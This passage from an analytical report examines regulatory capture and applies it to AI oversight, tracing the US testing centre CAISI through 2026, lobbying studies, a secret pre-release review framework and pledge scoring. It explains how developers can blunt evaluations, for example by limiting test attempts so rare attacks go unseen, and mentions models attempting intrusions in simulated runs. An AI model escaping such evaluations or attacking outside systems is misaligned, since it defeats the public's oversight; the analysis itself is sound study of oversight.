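Rees (1994) explained the difference in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them, which gave each a strong interest in the others' safety. Teams from the institute, including engineers on loan from other utilities, regularly visited and graded each plant. The grades went to a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose own plants might close if it had an accident. Insurers came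 to use the grades when they set premiums. A company that still refused to improve risked being reported to the government regulator.

Peer pressure therefore worked in the public's favour. The social ties that Kwak blamed for weak bank supervision were present here too, but these peers stood to lose from a colleague's carelessness. Rees's evidence comes mostly from interviews and documents, and the government regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement the institute produced. The institute can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid, which neither the institute nor the regulator had stopped over a period of years. Outsiders can't check the institute's grades because it keeps them confidential.

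The Oil Spill Commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology far more than utilities do. It also wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because a lobby's job is to resist regulation. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

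### What a list of disasters can't prove

Parliamentary inquiries usually examine regulators that have failed, so a feature that several of these agencies share may be just as common among successful ones. For example, the American nuclear regulator also recovers most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Delegation was likewise common while American aviation had a good safety record. The House Transportation Committee noted that American airlines had only one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, and that in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Delegation alone therefore can't explain the MAX, but this record doesn't show that delegation is safe, because most aircraft flying in those years had designs that the FAA approved earlier.

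Hindsight also distorts inquiries. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary, compared with 57 per cent of those who were told the flood had happened and asked to judge the city's earlier decision not to pay. An inquiry can partly correct for this by relying on what people wrote before the accident, which is why the simulator result of 2012 and the 500 deficiencies at Washington Mutual are good evidence. Even then, investigators look for warnings that came true and rarely count those that did not.

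Understaffing is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because an understaffed agency, like a captured one, accepts a company's word and makes decisions to meet deadlines. It could explain why the FAA never looked closely at MCAS and why the Minerals Management Service had no rule on pressure tests, but not why FAA managers overruled specialists who had already done the work or why the Office of Thrift Supervision ignored its own examiners. Understaffing may itself result from lobbying, if an industry has persuaded politicians to underfund its regulator. Investigators would have to check the agency's budget history for evidence of this. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, the Fukushima inquiry comes closest to showing capture, and the case for capture at the Atomic Energy Commission is the weakest.

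All these investigators could also compare an agency's conduct with a fairly definite standard. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds made it clear that a response of more than ten seconds was a serious finding. AI oversight has few settled technical standards of this kind. For example, there is no agreed limit on how often a model may attempt to break into an outside system in simulated runs. If an evaluator found that a model did so in 3 per cent of runs, an inquiry after an accident would struggle to decide whether the overseer had neglected its duty or made a reasonable judgement. The table compares the cases with AI oversight as it stood in December 2026.

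| Case | Main mechanism | Strength of evidence | Likeness to AI oversight | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and the 737 MAX | Company employees did the checks and did not pass on what they knew | Strong for concealment, moderate for capture | Developers do much of their own testing and know far more than CAISI does | The FAA could ground an aircraft and had written standards; CAISI has neither that power nor such standards |
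| Minerals Management Service | Politicians favoured production, and industry kept a safety rule voluntary | Strong for the delay, moderate for capture | The US government wants AI companies to grow quickly and relies on voluntary promises | CAISI does not collect revenue from developers, and drilling hazards were better understood |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Managers relied on the bank's promises and did not act on known faults; fees gave them a motive | Strong for inaction, weak for the effect of fees | An auditor under the Accord may depend on the company for its income | Congress pays for CAISI, and bank examiners had a legal right to see the books |
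| Atomic Energy Commission | One body had to promote an industry and regulate it | Strong for the conflict, weak for capture | CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business | CAISI issues no licences |
| Fukushima | Regulators depended on the companies' expertise and let them justify weak rules | Fairly strong for capture, disputed as the cause of the disaster | AI overseers also rely on companies for access and knowledge | Engineers had decades of experience with reactors and could estimate the size of a tsunami |
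| FDA deadlines | A target for speed may have crowded out care | Moderate, with disputed data | Testers often have little time before a release | The FDA can keep a drug off the market; a developer can release a model without CAISI's approval |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Companies watched one another because any accident could hurt them all | Moderate for success | The Accord has six signatories, few enough to watch one another | AI companies compete for customers, and a strong regulator does not stand behind their promises |

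## How do AI companies influence their overseers?

Investigators of Boeing and Washington Mutual obtained internal emails, but researchers who study AI companies have mostly had to work without such emails. Instead, they have interviewed policy experts, sorted news stories, counted the sources in public comments and read lobbying records. These methods can show how companies try to influence an overseer, but they seldom show whether the companies succeed.

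### The channels that experts and reporters notice

For their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February of that year. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in Europe. Nobody they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer presented a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

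| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies warn that regulation would lose America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers need companies' money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
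| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

These are counts of opinions, so they don't show that agenda-setting changed more decisions than private meetings did. Think-tank researchers see panels and policy papers but not phone calls between a company and a testing centre, so the counts for visible channels are probably too high. The list may also have prompted some answers, and the opinions of experts who follow the same news are not independent. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when policy has moved away from the public interest.

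The interviewees' accounts are more useful than the totals. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. An overseer can lose such an argument even if no one misleads it.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of influence, which they call mechanisms of capture. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had built up in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team chose these from 24,629 search results by keeping only Reuters stories, filtering the titles by keyword, picking out the relevant stories by hand and then taking a sample.

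The team found 249 instances, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 per cent of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14 per cent, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common justification, given in 16 per cent, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Those percentages depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Reporters can quote the public papers from a lawsuit, but a private meeting may leave no record. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

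A bigger problem is that some of the 27 patterns counted as capture don't involve influencing an overseer. Two of them are infringing copyright, which may do a lot of harm, and exaggerating what a product can do. Neither turns an overseer towards the company's interests. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't show any effect on regulation, so it is odd that they conclude policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

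### What companies tell regulators

Wagner's theory of information capture, if it applies to AI, predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to ten US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

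AI companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64 per cent of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. I read this narrowly, because Wagner's concern was sheer volume, and a comparison at equal length excludes it. They also left out reports that commenters had attached. A developer's most valuable information about its own model may need no citation, because nobody else has published it. Companies can also give an agency information before it publishes a proposal, as industry often did with the air-pollution rules, and the comments don't include it.

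Companies can also use safety research to argue against binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a circular argument about evaluations. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they also describe the science as too young to support a law. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, that the newness of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible and a law look less urgent.

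In 2021, during consultation on the EU's AI Act, Google made a similar argument about privacy technology. The draft law required that regulators get direct access to datasets. Google argued that this would be impossible for some systems that use techniques to keep data from the developer. Such a technique might both protect users and prevent inspection.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety tools fail. Their evidence is companies' public statements, which can't establish a motive or show that an argument worked. The science may well have been too young to support a rule. An honest scientist and a company trying to delay regulation would both say so. One way to tell them apart is to ask what result would make a rule timely, write down the answer, and see whether the company still stands by that answer when the result arrives.

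### Money and jobs

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the filings summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that title is a campaign group's total, which Infobae says differs from the filings because companies account for lobbying differently. All three companies spent more than they ever had in a quarter, but older firms had been spending at this level for years. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

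OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $9.4 million on lobbying in nine months, including the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That is close to CAISI's annual budget. However, most of the lobbying may have had nothing to do with testing, since the companies also lobbied on copyright, child safety, exports and data centres' electricity bills.

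OpenAI's filing relates most directly to the overseer's work. It lists contacts with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and its topics include cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and the oversight of AI safety. It doesn't disclose what OpenAI asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending doesn't prove that a company obtained favourable treatment, and that a listed topic doesn't reveal which side the company took.

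The companies have also lost some important fights. They failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Transformer's October 2025 opinion article *A deal not worth making* notes that supporters of such a ban could not find even 50 votes in the Senate. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. These defeats are evidence against the idea that the industry controls American AI policy, but they are weaker evidence about its influence over routine testing, which attracts much less attention than a Senate vote.

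There is less evidence about job moves. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the articles they analysed: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials still owned a stake in a company while in office. Wei and colleagues heard about Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act. They also heard about a senior aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who went to Microsoft.

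These are mostly politicians and their advisers. Neither study separately counts moves between AI laboratories and testing centres, to which the findings on patent examiners would be most relevant. One CAISI director has already lost the job because of ties to a company. But a strict ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who can test frontier models, because they learned how at a company that builds them.

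### What one evaluation requires

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the American institute had about a dozen staff in October 2024. The British one was much larger, with dozens of researchers and about £100 million. Neither had regulatory powers, and both would depend on the developer for most of what they needed to test an unreleased model.

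Suppose a testing centre wants to know whether such a model could break into a hospital's computer network. It would have to ask the developer for at least the following:

- The model, early enough to finish the test before release. The developer sets the release date and can move it.
- A version without safeguards. Otherwise the centre learns whether the model refuses to attack, and not whether it can.
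- Computing power. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer decides how many attempts the centre can make, and may be able to read the test questions.
- The developer's best tools and instructions for getting good work out of the model. A poor set-up makes a dangerous model look harmless.
- Full records of each attempt, including the model's intermediate reasoning. Without these, the centre may not be able to tell a near miss from a hopeless failure.
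- Engineers who can explain odd results. The people who know the model best all work for the company.
- Reports of incidents during the developer's own use. Perhaps the model has already tried something similar in-house.
- Confirmation that the model on sale is the one the centre tested.
- Permission to publish, if the agreement protects trade secrets.

The developer can influence the result by limiting testing time, without refusing access. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of 100, a centre with time for 50 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to 5 per cent. A developer that offers two days of access instead of two weeks has still cooperated, and its delay may be innocent.

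Other overseers also rely on the companies they watch, but rarely for so much at once. A car-safety laboratory, for example, can buy a car and crash it. AI testers can use a released model as customers do, but they need the company to give them access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

### Can companies capture an institute that has no power?

A company gains less from capturing an institute that can't fine it or block its products. Such an institute may also learn more, because engineers can discuss a flaw frankly when their words won't appear in an enforcement case. On this view, close cooperation is safe as long as someone else makes the rules. Araujo and colleagues call the early institutes' relationship with industry productively close, but note critics' concern that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

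In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats the American testing agreements of August 2024 as a sign that companies had persuaded the government to defer to the industry's expertise. The agreements alone can't establish that, since a government that wanted independent tests would also have needed access to the models.

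A better objection is that a company can withdraw the access it gave. In a hypothetical case, an institute finds a serious flaw in a model. Its director thinks a blunt public report has a one-in-three chance of ending the developer's cooperation, and the developer plans to release three more models next year. On average, the institute would lose the chance to test one of them if it published the blunt report. A milder report would warn the public less clearly but preserve the institute's access. An honest director might well choose the milder report for the sake of safety, and face the same choice the following year.

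This can happen without anyone at the developer making a threat, so an investigator would probably find no record of one. The two studies of influence channels were very unlikely to detect it. Wei and colleagues did not discuss private threats because they considered them less relevant to the United States, and Birhane and colleagues counted economic pressure on a government only where it was explicit.

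The developer also has something to lose by leaving, since it may want the institute's knowledge of attacks or a good result to show customers. After the government's intervention over Fable, it might also fear that officials would treat a refusal to cooperate as a reason to stop its next launch. The ability to withdraw access therefore gives a company strong influence over an institute with no outside backing, but less if others would penalize the company for refusing.

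### Who gains from a charge of capture?

People who fear capture disagree about what it would look like. Some expect large developers to obtain strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Dickinson adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI. Others expect weak rules that change nothing. Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* argues that a weak law is as bad as none, and calls for mandatory testing before release and a public-led plan.

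The experts interviewed in 2024 mostly feared weak regulation. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and one interviewee thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would press a regulator to protect them from AI.

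The two fears are compatible. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might support a law requiring what it already does, which would burden it little and force its competitors to catch up. The same company could then oppose anything stricter. When judging a company's position on a rule, it helps to ask what the rule would require it to change.

Companies that want no rule at all can also benefit from warning about "capture". Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings, including one in evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023. That year the firm also promised money to American political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. An investor in AI start-ups gains if strict rules fail, just as a large developer might gain if they pass. These interests do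 not make the argument wrong, but they are reasons to ask for the evidence behind it.

That evidence is hard to assemble. SB 1047, for example, would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. By Carpenter and Moss's tests of proof, the industry's intention is clear, and the outcome suited the companies that opposed the bill. But anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the bill served the public better than the alternatives, which people outside the industry disputed, and that the governor would have signed it without the companies' campaign.

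The most useful documents for investigating a testing centre would be drafts of a report from before and after the developer read it, with the developer's comments. An investigator could also compare the centre's reports on models that anyone can download, whose makers can't withdraw access, with its reports on models that it needs permission to test. Harsher reports on the downloadable models would be a warning sign but not proof, because many of the leading downloadable models come from China, and an American agency might have political reasons to be hard on them.

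## How has the US testing centre for AI changed since 2023?

The American testing centre has been renamed twice in three years. It was given a new mission with the first renaming, and the second left that mission almost unchanged. Its work changed little at first, but had changed a great deal by the time of the second renaming.

### Three names and two missions

The centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, after President Biden ordered the government to work towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". His order also required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the government. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the institute worked with more than 200 partners to develop science-based benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote good practice. President Trump repealed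 the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, which ended the requirement to share safety data but left the institute in place.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that researchers expect from future models but can't yet show in a test. CAISI also received the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

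Even so, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described at the time a centre whose main role was more or less the same. It would still test models, write voluntary guidance, make voluntary agreements with developers and act as the industry's main contact in government.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. That probably explains the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 wording on risks and on foreign regulation, with "SI" in place of "AI". It doesn't list publishing results among the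 centre's tasks, so the centre could stop publishing them without breaking any promise in the statement.

An earlier slide presentation shows the centre's priorities under Trump more clearly. In March NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first was to "support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", and the second was to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. The other three were to track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. The slides are not a mandate, but a centre with these priorities has to promote an industry while testing its products, the combination that caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

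### What the companies agreed to

The centre renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and targeted research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

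These public descriptions list the kinds of work involved but leave open the terms that would show how much influence a company has, such as how many days of access it must give, whether it can comment on a draft report, who decides on publication, and what happens if it leaves. Outsiders also can't tell what the renegotiation changed. It may only have replaced the word "safety" in a few places, or it may have removed a commitment to publish.

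White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its newest agreements while the president's staff completed an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

### Two directors leave in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials told the Journal they saw his removal as a result of the dispute.

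The director's removal seems to have reflected an objection to Anthropic rather than an effort to keep the centre independent of industry. Trump had earlier chosen two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as his main AI advisers, as the Associated Press noted in November. A White House that objected to industry ties in general would probably not have chosen them, although advising a president and running a test laboratory are different jobs.

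Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

In June, during Fall's short tenure, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks, which CAISI had no power to do. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions, saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall was behind talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access. The department's power to block models weakens any developer's threat to stop cooperating with the centre.

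### The executive order and its secret framework

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in a draft. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars officials from turning the process into a licensing system. That offers companies less protection than it seems to, because the government can still use export controls, as it did against Anthropic that same month, without relying on the order.

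Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains how the government decides which models the process covers:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a benchmark for a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.
2. They set a threshold on that benchmark, and the government classifies the benchmarking process.
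3. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model".

A developer would presumably learn its own result, but outsiders can't find out where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Hickok also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results, or even reveal that a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to a reporter and called the process "productive".

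The order also required a framework for how the voluntary reviews would work. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four federal bodies for the text and related records. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case.

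The framework had still not appeared by early November. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the index of withheld records.

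The index shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. It also lists 28 messages to AI developers, naming "trusted partners" whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were apparently running some form of the process five weeks before they finished the framework.

The government says it took these partners' names from confidential customer lists. If the developers supplied those lists, they helped decide who got early access to the most capable models, which is valuable to a bank or a security firm. That would give the industry some influence over who gets access, but it doesn't show whether the industry influences test results.

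### What the centre stopped publishing

The Journal's unnamed sources also said that in June, shortly after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally.

Other decisions that summer sidelined the centre. A White House national-security memo mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

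The centre kept publishing some work after the reported instruction. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI carried out in April, before the instruction, but the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the instruction. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models, or officials made an exception. The October guidance on AI incidents, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, shows that the centre could also still publish general advice for developers. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad, though public testing of American models does seem to have stopped.

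The centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The only sources for this claim are two unnamed former officials. It fits the Journal's account from June, but neither outlet named its sources, so outsiders cannot be sure that the two accounts came from different people. If the claim is true, its effect is uncertain. Critics feared that findings would be muted, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

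### Did the companies capture it?

Developers gain when a government laboratory keeps its criticisms private, so the halt on publication is the decision that most resembles capture. Proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would require showing that companies wanted the halt and helped bring it about. The available accounts give little support to either claim. According to them, the halt was ordered by officials who wanted security to play a bigger role in testing, while OpenAI was talking to the administration about preserving CAISI's power. In early June, OpenAI also published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. The company has also called for mandatory testing.

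OpenAI's support may still be self-interested, since a company could reasonably prefer an overseer it knew. OpenAI had worked with the centre since 2024, and CAISI had no power to stop a release. The alternative was a process led by security officials, who might judge a model too risky and delay it.

Mandatory testing might also burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI, which already submits its models. The White House previewed the framework to large companies but largely left out developers of open-source models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the large companies could therefore prepare for rules that their open-source rivals had not seen. Semafor observed that a company left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part.

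These are good reasons to distrust a company's praise for its overseer, but they don't explain what happened to CAISI. The centre lost authority to security officials, and its budget in November was still $10 million a year. If OpenAI had captured the process, the centre would presumably have gained money and authority.

The idea that the industry weakened the executive order is harder to dismiss. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was among the White House advisers who warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment. Trump gave much the same reason for cancelling the first signing, and the early-access period fell from 90 days to 30. This could be cultural capture, with officials adopting the outlook of investors they knew, but it could equally be that Trump wanted American companies to move fast and would have wanted this without the industry's encouragement.

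The evidence is mixed on whether AI developers shaped the framework. People who spoke to Semafor said that four large developers had not seen its details before the August briefing, so those developers are unlikely to have written it. But Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, since a company can influence a text without reading the final version.

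### A change of political direction

The evidence is strongest for political redirection. Lutnick publicly announced the new 2025 mission, and Trump signed the order that gave the NSA's director the final decision on which models to cover. The evidence for the halt on publication is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources, though they named Cairncross as one of those responsible.

The administration did not necessarily have a single plan. Some officials were upset with Cairncross and believed that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shared Cairncross's wish for more attention to security, while Sacks worried about delays. Part of the change looks like an ordinary contest between agencies for control of model testing, which the Commerce Department's small centre lost. The mission statement did not change, so the case resembles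 what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, in which officials put existing rules to a new use.

The public learned of the June 2026 halt only through leaks, unlike the 2025 redirection. In August, legislators were asking why the reports had suddenly stopped.

### Could the centre simply have run out of money?

A shortage of money is a poor explanation for a sudden stop, and it can't explain an instruction to remove an announcement. Underfunding and the loss of staff might well mean that CAISI takes months to write up each result, but it still had enough staff to complete its assessment of GLM-5.2 during the supposed silence.

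Money probably mattered indirectly. A president worried about cyberattacks had an obvious reason to turn to the NSA, a large intelligence agency with expertise in them. CAISI was poorly placed to defend its role because it had a small budget and its director, Fall, had been in the job for less than two months. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called on Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST, which would at least make it harder to abolish.

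### The case for secrecy

Administration officials had a real security problem, because Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and a detailed public report on such a model might help people misuse it. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The Semafor column goes further, arguing that the tests are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway, and that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

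The treatment of Chinese models fits this explanation. Anyone could download and test GLM-5.2, so an American report on it would reveal little that an attacker could not discover alone. But the same pattern would appear if officials wanted to spare American companies from criticism or show that Chinese models were worse, so it is weak evidence for any of these motives.

Secrecy should go no further than the danger requires, and the case for this much secrecy is less convincing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could keep dangerous details secret and still publish its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria. The White House has not claimed that everything it withholds is classified. A spokesperson said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would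 "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The halt on CAISI's reports also seems wider than the stated problem. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, while the reported instruction covered the centre's model assessments in general. Officials said the halt would last while the government implemented the order. They had finished the framework by the beginning of August, but the reports on American models had still not resumed in November. Implementation may involve more than the framework, and the NSA may have good reasons to continue the halt, but the administration could state those reasons without describing any attack. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter also overshadows consumer protection,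 privacy and civil rights, which gain little from classified testing.

### The missing documents

The June instruction to CAISI, if anyone wrote it down, is the most useful missing document. Its wording would show whether it covered all models or only American ones, what reason officials gave, and when it was supposed to end. An email from a developer asking for the halt would be direct evidence of capture. No such email has become public, but the journalists relied on people's accounts and may not have seen the correspondence.

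Drafts of the executive order, with companies' comments, would help explain the change from 90 days to 30. The charge of industry influence would be much stronger if a company proposed the shorter period and officials adopted its argument. A company's approval would show only that it liked the result if the president's staff had already chosen 30 days.

The security explanation would be hard to dispute if the unpublished assessments contained working methods of attack on almost every page. If they mostly contained grades and general criticism that the centre could have published safely, officials would have to explain why they withheld them. A congressional committee could obtain the assessments and compare them with the reports the centre published before June.

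The Freedom of Information Act allows a judge to read withheld records in private, so a court could check the government's reasons for keeping the seven-page framework secret without releasing it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

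## Have AI companies kept their pledges, and who checks?

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer has kept a promise to protect the model from theft or to tell other companies about dangers the developer has found. The White House collected such promises in 2023 without setting up any way to check them. Four university researchers, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, eventually did the checking. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

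### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The eight commitments range from testing models to supporting research on society's greatest challenges, but they don't specify what would count as keeping them. So the researchers turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no question. Two researchers separately searched each company's public documents for answers and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

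One of the phrases, from the promise to protect model weights, commits companies to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", which means a way of noticing employees who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic received the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy it wrote for itself, indicates that such a programme exists. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model. Amazon may well watch its staff closely, and the researchers had no way to see whether Anthropic's programme was robust, so the score measures only whether they found enough relevant published evidence.

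OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four. The paper's results section gives an average of 53.3 per cent, which matches the detailed scores, though summaries of the paper give 52, 53 or 54.

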